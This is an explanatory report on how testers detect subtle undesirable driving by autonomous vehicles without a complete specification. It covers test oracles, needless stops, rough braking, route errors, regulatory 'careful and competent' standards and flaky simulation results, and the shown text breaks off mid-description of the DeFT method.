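# Detecting subtle undesirable behaviour in autonomous driving systems without a full specification

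## What does it mean to test a driving system without a full specification?

An autonomous driving system is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Driverless taxis are the best-known use. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles this way, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Before a new version goes onto the road, engineers run it through large numbers of test situations, most of them simulated. After each run, a person or a program has to decide whether the vehicle drove acceptably.

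Subtle undesirable behaviour is usually much harder to detect than a crash. It is driving that informed people would reject even though it involves no collision, no dangerous proximity and no clear breach of traffic law, such as taking a pointless detour or braking hard on an open road. A program could find all such driving if it had a complete written specification of good driving to compare against. No such specification exists, so testers work from partial ones.

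### From sensor data to steering

For most of the field's history, engineers built the driving system as a chain of separate modules. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe the usual arrangement. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light and returns a cloud of points in three dimensions) supply the raw data. The rest of the chain then does the following:

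- Localisation works out where the vehicle is, typically by matching the lidar points to features stored in a detailed map.
- Perception finds the lanes, the traffic lights and the objects nearby, and estimates where those objects are and how fast they are moving.
- Prediction estimates where each moving object will go over the next several seconds.
- Planning picks a route through the road network, then a manoeuvre (follow the lane, change lane, stop), then an exact path with a speed at each point.
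- Control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Authors divide a driving system into stages differently, but the order of the stages hardly varies. Tang and colleagues, for instance, count localisation as part of perception and prediction as part of planning. The choice of manoeuvre matters most for subtle undesirable behaviour, because a car can locate itself perfectly, recognise every object around it, and still stop where no sensible driver would.

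The alternative is one trained network, which the industry calls an end-to-end system. It turns camera images and other sensor data into steering and acceleration, with no hand-written rules in between. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common way to train one. First, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in a very large set of recordings. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as wider safety margins or smoother changes of speed. Tesla moved to this design in 2024, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach.

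Many systems fall somewhere in between. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, uses "end-to-end" for learned systems whose training is organised around the final driving behaviour, whatever their internal parts. Waymo's system is a hybrid. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains the components together, but they also output explicit objects and road maps, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path before the car follows it.

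The design affects how much a tester can learn after a bad drive. With separate modules, an engineer can read the list of detected objects, see that it was correct, and trace a needless stop to a particular rule in the planning code. A single network has no such rule to inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, conceding that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug". Tesla abandoned it anyway because "codifying human values was really difficult". Testers face the same difficulty, because someone who cannot express good driving as code will also struggle to express it as a test.

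What a tester can observe under either design is the driving itself, meaning the vehicle's position, heading and speed over time.

### Scenarios, runs and verdicts

A scenario is one test situation, consisting of a road, a driving task, and the other vehicles, people and objects with their movements. Engineers often build a scenario from scenes. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues) defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes.

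A simulation run is one execution of a scenario with a particular driving system controlling the tested vehicle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. The tester supplies the tested vehicle's starting state $q_0$ and the states $s_0, \ldots, s_n$ of everything else that moves. The driving system then produces the vehicle's later states, $q_1, \ldots, q_n$. The tester has to judge the recorded sequence of pairs $(q_0, s_0), \ldots, (q_n, s_n)$.

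This notation fixes the other traffic in advance. In a closed-loop simulation, though, which Waymo considers critical for testing, the surrounding vehicles react to the tested car, so a run can turn out differently from what the tester intended. The industry body ASAM allows for this in its scenario standard. ASAM's *Key terminology* notes that when a user asks for a cut-in, where another car moves into the gap ahead, the instance executed might differ from the request.

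Judging a test run requires an oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether the observed behaviour passes or fails. If there is a specification, meaning a statement of what the system must and must not do, the oracle can apply it. For example, a program that squares numbers has a one-line specification, which is that the output equals the input times itself. This specification is complete because it covers every input, so the oracle is trivial.

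*A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) treats driving oracles as small programs that read the record of a drive and return a score. One example subtracts a point for every recorded moment above the speed limit. Another awards a point when the car comes within twelve metres of its destination, and a third subtracts a point each time the car stays on a lane line for more than three seconds. Each example is precise but covers only a small part of driving well.

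The choice of checks can change how driving programs rank. Evans and colleagues applied three existing sets of checks to 474 path-planning programs that students had written for an online course. The resulting rankings of the programs agreed strongly for one pair of sets and only moderately for the other two pairs.

### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* described software for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the right answer is possible in principle but too laborious in practice. People often write a program because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with.

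*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. The survey notes that researchers have made great advances in generating test inputs automatically, but these advances don't help determine whether the resulting behaviour is correct. Without an automatic check, a person has to judge it. This soon becomes impractical for driving, since Waymo's simulations alone cover tens of billions of miles. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating these systems.

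Barr and colleagues write that a tester without a full specification may still hope to build a partial oracle, which can judge some behaviours or scenarios but not others.

Their definitions also make it possible to state exactly how an oracle can go wrong. Let $G$ be an imaginary perfect oracle, which they call the ground truth, and let $D$ be the oracle the tester really has. For an observed behaviour $a$, write $G(a)$ when the behaviour is truly acceptable and $D(a)$ when the tester's oracle accepts it. Then $D$ is sound if

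$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a),$$

so that everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if

$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a),$$

so that it accepts everything acceptable. A breach of soundness is a missed failure: the car drove badly and the oracle let it pass. A breach of completeness is a false alarm: the car drove acceptably and the oracle flagged it.

Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody can know $G$ except in trivial cases. For driving, the nearest substitute for $G$ is the judgement of informed people. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore proposes a softer definition, in which an oracle is a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed but sometimes points to the wrong decision.

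### What a collision check leaves open

The most common and simplest driving oracle fails a run if the tested vehicle hits something and passes it otherwise. Li and colleagues note that some test methods reduce safety to this check alone.

In the terms above, a collision check is nearly complete but far from sound. Avoiding collisions is necessary for good driving but far from sufficient, since a car that crawls along an empty street avoids them too. A fail is therefore strong evidence of a fault, while a pass is very little evidence that the car drives well. This makes the check a partial oracle, and a pass is best treated as no verdict.

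Even a "necessary" requirement needs a qualification, because some tests make it impossible to meet. Li and colleagues criticise test generators that send another car across the tested vehicle's path too late for any brakes to prevent a crash. The crash is a false alarm, since the driving system could not have avoided it. They also describe the opposite error, a pass that may hide a fault. If a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without any adjustment, it passes the test, but the tester cannot tell whether it detected the light or would have driven through whatever the colour.

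Testers usually add a few more checks. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports on 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that automatically generates driving scenarios to find failures. At least one check fired in 169 of them. The car ran a red light in 150 runs, left the lane in 76, collided in 23 and got stuck in 10, with some runs counted more than once. A collision check alone would have caught at most 23 runs. A manual audit found that 13 of the 169 runs had the wrong combination of failure labels and marked another 19 as uncertain.

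The other 831 runs triggered none of the four labels, but they were not necessarily good drives, because no label covers harsh braking, detours or short pointless stops.

Formal safety standards can deliberately leave the same gap. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets out a framework for evaluating safety on limited-access highways and excludes comfort, energy efficiency and traffic-flow efficiency from its scope. That is reasonable for a safety document, but it leaves a good deal of bad driving unevaluated.

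### The boxes beside the road

A self-driving car is following a single-lane road. The lane is clear, there is no traffic light, and nobody is about to cross. A cardboard box stands on each side of the road, just outside the lane. A human driver would drive between the boxes, perhaps a little more slowly. The car stops and waits indefinitely, because the boxes don't move.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found this stop in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. As security researchers, they worried that somebody might place the boxes on purpose, but litter could cause the same stop by accident.

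They also checked that the problem was not an artefact of simulation. In a parking lot, they marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide, put a cardboard box and a trash can beside it, and drove a car along it by hand while recording the sensor data. When they fed the recording to Autoware, it detected both objects correctly, but its planner issued a stop decision in every frame. The fault was therefore in the planning code, which keeps such a wide margin around each object that it treats an empty lane as blocked.

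The usual checks do badly on this stop. The car hits nothing, endangers nobody, keeps to its lane and the speed limit, and runs no red light. A "stuck" check, which fires when a car has stood still for too long, would eventually detect the stop. But it would also fire for a car waiting properly behind a fallen tree, and it would miss the stop if someone carried a box away before the time ran out.

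Traffic law offers some guidance here. Wan and colleagues cite a rule that a vehicle "should never block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic". A police officer could apply that to a queue behind the stopped car, but a program would first need a definition of "normal and reasonable". In its list of test scenarios, France's transport ministry (DGITM, 2025) makes the same distinction between the highway code's binary requirements, such as halting at a stop sign, and its "fuzzy" ones, such as how to merge from a side road. The rule against blocking traffic also wouldn't apply if no one were behind the car, even though the passenger would still be sitting in a stationary car on a clear road.

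Wan and colleagues write the missing requirement as a single line of logic:

$$\text{IsSafeToDrive} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Stop}$$

A car should not stop if it is safe to drive on. This rule would catch every needless stop if a program could work out when driving on is safe. A simulator can detect a collision directly, but whether it is safe to drive on depends on the car's surroundings and how they might change, and Wan and colleagues found no clear boundary to encode. They instead used conditions they could compute. For example, if every nearby object is stationary and lies completely outside the lane, a car following that lane should keep going. This condition applies to boxes sitting beside the lane but not to a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb.

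A tester without a full specification may still have several kinds of partial knowledge. Some driving rules are written down, and some scores combine them. Some changes to a scene should make no difference to the driving. Another version of the system, or a human driver, may have handled the same scenario, which allows a comparison. People can give their opinion of recorded drives, and a program can learn to predict it. The driving system produces internal signals, such as measures of its own uncertainty, and there are records of what vehicles did on public roads and who complained.

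## Which behaviours are undesirable without being safety violations?

Subtle undesirable behaviour is defined by the judgement of informed people, because a passenger who feels the car brake hard may not have seen a child running towards the kerb. "Subtle" means that the usual automatic checks barely register the behaviour. A person may still notice it at once, and it can even injure someone.

Researchers have not agreed on a list of such behaviours. The working classification below sorts them by what an observer outside the software can see, because the cause is often unknown. One event can belong to several classes.

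| Class | Definition | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Needless caution | The car stops, crawls or refuses to proceed when it could lawfully and safely go on | Time spent stationary or very slow with a free path ahead |
| Poor route or lane choice | The car takes a clearly worse road or lane than another one available | Distance or time driven, divided by that of the best available route |
| Rough or erratic control | The car brakes, accelerates or steers more sharply than the situation requires | Peak deceleration, jerk, number of steering reversals |
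| Hesitation and inconsistency | The car wavers between actions, or acts differently in scenes that differ only in irrelevant ways | Repeated starts and stops; distance between the paths driven in the two scenes |
| Disruption of other road users | The car delays or obstructs others more than its own trip requires | Minutes of delay to others; number of vehicles that had to brake or swerve |
| Unannounced change after an update | A new software version drives differently, without warning to people who relied on the old behaviour | A shift in any of these measures between versions |

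### Needless caution

The stop between two cardboard boxes is unusually clear because Wan, Shen and colleagues traced it to the planning code. Incidents reported from the street can rarely be traced this way. In *Causing Waymo Problems*, Ecker describes a video from Atlanta in which three Waymos stand at a flashing red light, one in each lane, with several cars stuck behind them. A driver at a flashing red light should stop, give way, and go on when it is safe, as at a stop sign. The Waymos were right to stop, but bystanders objected that they didn't move on. Ecker asked Waymo for comment but published no reply, so the cause is unknown.

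This shows the weakness of the measurable sign, which is that someone has to establish that the path ahead was free. A video shot from behind may not show a pedestrian at the far kerb, and it would not show a failed sensor. A car that stops because it can no longer sense its surroundings properly is behaving as its engineers intended, but from outside it looks the same as a car that stops for no reason.

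### Poor route or lane choice

Hively (2026) reported in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that riders of Waymo, Zoox and Tesla robotaxis have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Several detailed complaints about routes come from Tesla's service in Texas. In *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride*, Lambert (2026) reported in August that some of the loudest critics were Tesla ambassadors and repeat owners.

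One of them, Reggie Overton, booked the ride mentioned in Lambert's title. 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi接连翻车* (2026), a Chinese report on the same complaints, reports that customer support blamed a system bug for the 66-minute estimate. The estimate then fell to 16 minutes and rose to 57, although the route never changed. Overton's party got out partway and took an Uber.

If 16 minutes was a fair time for the trip, the original estimate was about four times as long as it should have been. Most people could walk 2.3 miles in about 45 minutes. But nobody rode to the end, so the route, the estimate or both may have been at fault.

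Another rider in the same report, posting as TexasTSLA, described a car that kept driving past the destination without stopping, until the passengers got out and walked. This would be easy to detect with the ratio in the table, since each extra pass adds distance.

Lane choice is harder to judge, because a bad lane is often also an illegal one. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) describes how Robert Foster saw a Cruise car drift into a bike lane in Austin. He waited at the intersection to see whether it would happen again, and within minutes two more Cruise cars turned left into the same bike lane. The repetition makes chance unlikely, but it doesn't reveal the cause. If local law clearly forbids driving there, the behaviour is a traffic violation and falls outside the definition of subtle undesirable behaviour.

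### Rough or erratic control

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, $j = da/dt$. Suppose a car travelling at a steady speed brakes until it is decelerating at 4 m/s². If the deceleration builds up over two seconds, the average jerk is 2 m/s³, and passengers have time to brace themselves. If it builds up in half a second, the average jerk is 8 m/s³, and their heads snap forward.

The best-documented harm of this kind is to test drivers, who sit at the wheel of systems under development, ready to take over. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published an analysis of records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. It found 16 injuries among Waymo's driving contractors in 2024 and 2025 and up to eight at Zoox (reported in 凤凰网, *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品*, 2026). Most came from hard braking or quick turns without a collision. The drivers suffered sprains, back pain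 and whiplash.

The braking had several different explanations, and sometimes none:

- A test driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a braking event that nobody explained, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026).
- Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist.
- Some stops were "nogo" events, in which the driving software shuts down completely because of an internal problem.
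- One Waymo braked hard for children in its path, and the test driver needed 175 days off work, as Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports.

The stop for the children was probably correct, despite the injury. Zoox likewise replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary. An accelerometer could record the same deceleration and jerk in all four cases, so these measures show how rough a stop was but not whether the car needed to make it.

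Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026) notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the injury counts don't show that the cars are getting rougher. Some of the vehicles were Toyota Highlanders fitted with sensors, which may ride differently from the robotaxis that carry passengers. But Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

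Passengers report similar behaviour. According to Potter, in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson said a Tesla robotaxi he rode in slammed on its brakes for obstacles that were not there. The car also reportedly ran red lights, which is a traffic violation. A single drive can therefore contain both kinds of failure, so a tester has to judge each event separately.

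### Hesitation and inconsistency

Two Waymos stopped nose to side at a dead-end intersection in San Francisco's North Beach and did not move for several minutes. Carscoops reports that a third Waymo then arrived, stopped and blocked the street. A bystander could not tell whether the first two cars were yielding to each other, but if they were, each one's caution might have looked reasonable on its own.

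Inconsistency shows up only when somebody compares two drives, because the second might seem acceptable on its own. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for testing path choices, gives an example from simulation. The driving system first takes the best path along a road. When two small obstacles are added on the lane boundaries, that path remains open, with more than half a metre between the car and each obstacle, but the system takes a worse one.

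However, cars can behave consistently and still drive badly. The three Waymos in Atlanta all did the same thing, so comparing them with each other would not have shown anything wrong.

### Disruption of other road users

On May 20, 2026, a driver named Emily posted a video from behind two Waymos at a traffic light. *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* (Wilson, 2026) reports her account that the cars had not moved for 50 minutes, while the light turned green about ten times, and that she had called 911. One Waymo then began to reverse, which opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind guided Emily out through it.

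The times are Emily's estimates. Ten cycles in 50 minutes is five minutes per cycle, which is long for a traffic light, so at least one of the figures is probably rough. Wilson gives no cause and had no reply from Waymo. A breakdown or a lost connection could have produced the same scene, so it would be wrong to call this needless caution. Whatever the cause, it delayed the people behind, and a tester could measure that delay.

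Larger events make it harder to say how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on July 4, 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reports that Waymos blocked intersections afterwards and that some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several Waymos ran out of battery in the gridlock, and tow trucks could not reach them. Waymo said that its cars "contributed to congestion" in one neighbourhood but that the trouble had several causes. Measuring the company's share would require an estimate of how long the jam would have lasted without its cars.

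### Unannounced change after an update

A change in driving style can be undesirable even if the new style would be acceptable on its own. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers learn what to expect from a robotaxi, and they may still act on that expectation after the style changes.

The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymos used to be so polite that nobody in a hurry wanted to be behind one, but had become assertive and were "getting impatient with pedestrians". At a four-way stop with several lanes, for instance, one set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

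These anecdotes suggest a change but cannot establish its size, and a bystander cannot tell which software release caused it, if any did. The developer's engineers are much better placed to find out, because they can run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and compare the results. Another of the newspaper's examples, an illegal U-turn that police in San Bruno witnessed, falls outside this class because it is a traffic violation.

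### Where researchers draw the line

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) separates safety violations from two other types of failure, traffic-rule violations and driving-mission violations.

A safety violation is a collision or a hazardous closeness to something. To avoid one, the tested car $A$ must keep at least a fixed distance $c$ from every other object $O$ at every moment $t$:

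$$\forall t\ \forall O:\ \text{dist}(A_t, O_t) \geq c$$

A traffic-rule violation is a blatant breach such as speeding or leaving the lane. A driving-mission violation means that the car unexpectedly fails to do its task, for example by not going through an intersection when there is no safety concern, or by not reaching the destination. But the formal check compares only the car's final position with the destination, so a car that sat through several green lights would pass if it arrived before the scenario's time limit.

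Cheng and colleagues instead divide requirements into two groups. Safety-critical requirements are essential for safe operation. Non-safety-critical requirements do not directly affect safety but matter to users, and include efficient motion, passenger comfort and energy use.

The two schemes disagree on several of the behaviours above:

| Behaviour | Wan and colleagues (2024) | Cheng and colleagues |
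|---|---|---|
| Collision | Safety violation | Safety-critical |
| Speeding | Traffic-rule violation, also described as safety-critical | Safety-critical |
| Never reaching the destination | Driving-mission violation | Safety-critical |
| Arriving by a needless detour | No violation | Non-safety-critical |
| Hard braking on a clear road | No violation | Non-safety-critical |

The row on never arriving matters most in practice. Cheng and colleagues list reaching the destination without collisions or traffic violations as a single safety-critical requirement. A car that stands harmlessly in an empty street therefore fails on safety in their scheme, but only fails its mission in the other.

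The choice also affects what a tool reports. Decictor tests "non-safety-critical" performance, but it discards any run in which the car fails to complete its task, on the grounds that existing checks for timeouts and collisions already catch those. It keeps the runs in which the car arrives by a worse path, so its results leave out cars that get stuck.

The definition of subtle undesirable behaviour includes behaviours from more than one category in each scheme. It covers mission failures that endanger nobody and break no clear rule, as well as inefficient and uncomfortable driving.

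The test drivers' injuries show that comfort does not fit neatly into a category that excludes safety. Hard braking on a clear road can cause whiplash without a collision, a near miss or a broken traffic rule. Cheng and colleagues themselves warn that poor path choices can raise safety risks.

### When caution becomes dangerous

A near miss lies outside the definition even though nobody gets hurt, because dangerous proximity is already a safety matter. What counts as a near miss depends on the distance $c$. If a tester sets $c$ at half a metre, passing an object at 40 centimetres is a safety violation, but passing it at 60 centimetres is not. A single fixed distance is crude, because half a metre is ample when passing a traffic cone at walking pace but frightening when passing a cyclist at 40 miles per hour.

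Needless stops are harder to classify, because the same stop may be harmless or may lead to a crash, depending on the other traffic. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it without trouble. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

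Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found this case among 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. The stop was a safety failure from the start, not just after 138 seconds, because it was already dangerous when the first four drivers avoided a crash through luck or care. A tester should therefore judge a stop by the risk it creates when it happens. By this standard, a needless stop is a safety failure in a freeway lane but only a subtle undesirable behaviour on an empty residential street.

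In 48 of the 78 cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but 24 of those Waymos were rightly stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Understanding AI identifies only a couple of rear-end crashes that may have followed phantom braking, meaning braking for something that is not there. In one, Waymo wrote that the car had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the car began to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason.

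Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious. This is a journalist's reading of the company's own crash reports, and it covers only stops that ended in a serious crash. Those reports omit needless stops that led to nothing, which are probably far more numerous.

### Who decides that a behaviour is undesirable?

Informed people can still want different things from the same drive. A passenger would like the car to stop right at the door, while the drivers and cyclists behind want the lane kept clear. Understanding AI describes a crash in San Francisco in which another vehicle hit a Waymo standing in a no-stopping zone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told the publication that one could ask either whether the stop was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?" Human taxi drivers often stop where they shouldn't, so an oracle based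 on the law would flag many stops that an oracle based on custom would pass.

People similarly disagree about how assertive an autonomous car should be. A Waymo that yields to everyone pleases a driver trying to merge but annoys its own passenger. If engineers make it more assertive, the passenger arrives sooner, but pedestrians may feel less safe crossing in front of it.

Developers have strong reasons to prefer a stationary car. In 2023 a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Understanding AI suggests, without confirmation from Waymo, that this may have led Waymo to make its cars more reluctant to move after a crash. Staying still is usually the right response, but in November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car ran over the teenager's foot and stayed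 on it for more than eight minutes.

Cities care about the total disruption on their streets. After the July 4 fireworks, Bilal Mahmood of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors demanded an explanation from city departments, and Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to set operating standards for driverless cars at major events. The industry calls such unscripted situations edge cases. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that some of them are "not necessarily edge cases for transportation", because big crowds are part of an ordinary city weekend.

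Waymo responded that its rate of edge cases was falling as it expanded, but a city could still be worse off. The fleet more than quintupled between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, to nearly 4,000 cars. If each car drives about as much as before, the rate would have to fall by more than 80 percent to keep the total number of incidents level. If it fell by less, a developer tracking incidents per mile would record an improvement even though a city could be counting more blocked intersections.

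## Why is automatic detection hard when no complete specification exists?

Even if everyone agreed whose opinion of a drive should count, a tester would still have to turn that opinion into a program. Two sets help to show what can go wrong. Take one scenario and imagine every way the car could drive through it. Let $A$ be the set of drives that informed people would accept, which nobody can write out in full. Let $N$ be the set of drives that satisfy the conditions the tester knows to be necessary, such as hitting nothing. If those conditions really are necessary, every acceptable drive meets them, so

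$$A \subseteq N.$$

A drive outside $N$ is certainly bad, but a drive inside $N$ may be good or may lie in the gap $N \setminus A$, which contains the bad drives that meet every known condition. If the only known condition is to avoid collisions, the stop between the cardboard boxes is in this gap.

All missed failures lie in this gap. The tester can shrink it by adding conditions, but a condition that isn't necessary also excludes some acceptable drives, which become false alarms.

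### Many good ways through one scene

A detector cannot reliably find bad behaviour by failing every drive that departs from one good reference drive, because $A$ usually contains several very different drives. For example, a robot crossing a crowded space can choose between different but equally valid paths (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*).

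For some simple scenes, Li and colleagues can calculate which choices are safe. Suppose the tested car is joining a priority road, travelling at speed $v_e$, and is $x_e$ metres from the merge point. A second car is approaching on the priority road at the speed limit $v_l$, $x_a$ metres from the merge point. A third car is stationary $x_f$ metres past the merge point.

The tested car can safely wait if its braking distance $B(v_e)$ is no longer than the road it has left:

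$$B(v_e) \leq x_e.$$

It can safely go first if it reaches the merge point before the second car and can then stop behind the third:

$$T(x_e, v_e) \leq \frac{x_a}{v_l} \quad\text{and}\quad B(V(x_e, v_e)) \leq x_f.$$

Here $T$ is the time the tested car takes to reach the merge point while accelerating, and $V$ is its speed when it gets there.

For example, suppose the car is 20 metres away at 5 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and can brake at 4 m/s². Waiting is safe, because it can stop in about 3 metres. If it accelerates, it reaches the merge point in 2.6 seconds at about 10 m/s, and would then need 13 metres to stop. A second car travelling at 15 m/s covers 39 metres in that time. So if the second car is more than 39 metres away and the third is at least 13 metres past the merge point, both waiting and going satisfy the conditions. A test that requires the car to match a single reference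 drive would wrongly fail it for making the other choice.

But safe choices are not always acceptable. With the second car 45 metres away, most drivers would probably wait, since the formula treats cars as points and leaves no margin. If it were 300 metres away, waiting would be silly. Waiting stops being acceptable somewhere in between, but the formula doesn't give that distance.

Li and colleagues varied these distances in tests of eight open driving systems. Apollo was needlessly cautious in 12.7% of its tests of merging at a yield sign. Autoware did not change lanes from any of the four starting states the researchers tried, even when there was ample room. If the only check is for collisions, these drives lie in the gap between $N$ and $A$. But the calculation relies on a single conflict with one approaching car, so it would be much harder to apply to a street full of pedestrians and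 cyclists.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Adding conditions is difficult because most driving rules have exceptions. For example, the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems has a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal for guidance on this provision, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), excludes normal interaction, such as using on-ramps, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns. All of these can force other drivers to adapt their speed, so a test that counts the vehicles that had to slow down for the tested car could wrongly report a breach.

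The simple count would flag all of these. Exempting them by name would not be enough, because they are only examples. Stopping to let an ambulance through or waiting for a dog to leave the road also delays the cars behind. A program would need some way to recognise each case, as with the rule against blocking "normal and reasonable" traffic.

Requirements can also conflict. Suppose a comfort rule limits braking to 2 m/s². A car travelling at 13 m/s (about 30 miles per hour) then needs 42 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car has to brake at about 3.4 m/s² to stop in time, which breaks the comfort rule. Ranking safety above comfort resolves this conflict. The ranking is less helpful if the pedestrian is standing at the kerb and might step out, because the right amount of braking then depends on how likely that is.

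### "Careful and competent"

The legal standard of good driving mostly describes a kind of driver rather than specific behaviour. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the same phrase is the legal benchmark for whether a human drives safely.

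In June 2026 the department published ten draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). For example, a self-driving vehicle should drive "smoothly, safely and in a stable manner", respond to hazards with "contextually appropriate action" and "behave in a predictable manner". Hard braking on an empty road would clearly breach the first of these, but the principles don't include the threshold for smoothness that an oracle would need. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027.

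The department acknowledges that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. In a previous consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that it would reduce collisions. In six workshops, members of the public often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but they could readily describe the behaviour they associated with it.

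Some respondents suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this, partly because early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. In any case, a collision target would not measure behaviour such as needless detours.

Other authorities face the same problem. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a definition based on a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The UN regulation requires safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the regulation on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

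A British proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies this level of safety. It allows manufacturers to compare the system with either a reference driver or a set of behaviours. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same legal standard using different oracles.

A court can apply such open-ended wording after hearing evidence about one incident, but a test program needs its criteria in advance.

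Developers can ask experts to judge the runs, but experts disagree too. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that experts' verdicts depend heavily on their experience and may be unreliable. Yousefizadeh and colleagues note that experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in novel situations. Neither work measures how often experts disagree.

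### The same scenario can pass and fail

The same software can drive the same scenario differently each time, so even with a perfect oracle, a test can be flaky, meaning that it passes on some runs and fails on others.

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, measured how consistently collisions recur when the same scenario is rerun in Apollo. They generated 6,158 scenarios with eight automatic tools, including DriveFuzz and Decictor, and ran each scenario ten times. The first run ended in a collision in 658 scenarios. Each later round reproduced 564 to 598 of those collisions (86% to 91%), but only 471 (72%) recurred in every round.

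In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks the tested car's path, and another vehicle is waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, Apollo drove around the obstacle and stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In other runs, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the vehicle. If the chance of failure is 20% per run, a tester who runs the scenario once has an 80% chance of missing it. The tester would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since $1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 0.96$.

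Huai and colleagues traced the variation to the timing of messages between Apollo's modules. The modules run in parallel, and the planner starts each calculation with the latest message it has received from each of the others. The planner always gives the same output for the same input, but if a message arrives slightly late, the planner uses older information and may choose a different manoeuvre.

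Their method, DeFT, uses this to make failures repeatable:

1. It records the messages between modules during a full simulation, along with every path the planner produces.
2. For each path, it works out which messages the planner probably used. It rules out any that came too late and favours the most recent of the rest.
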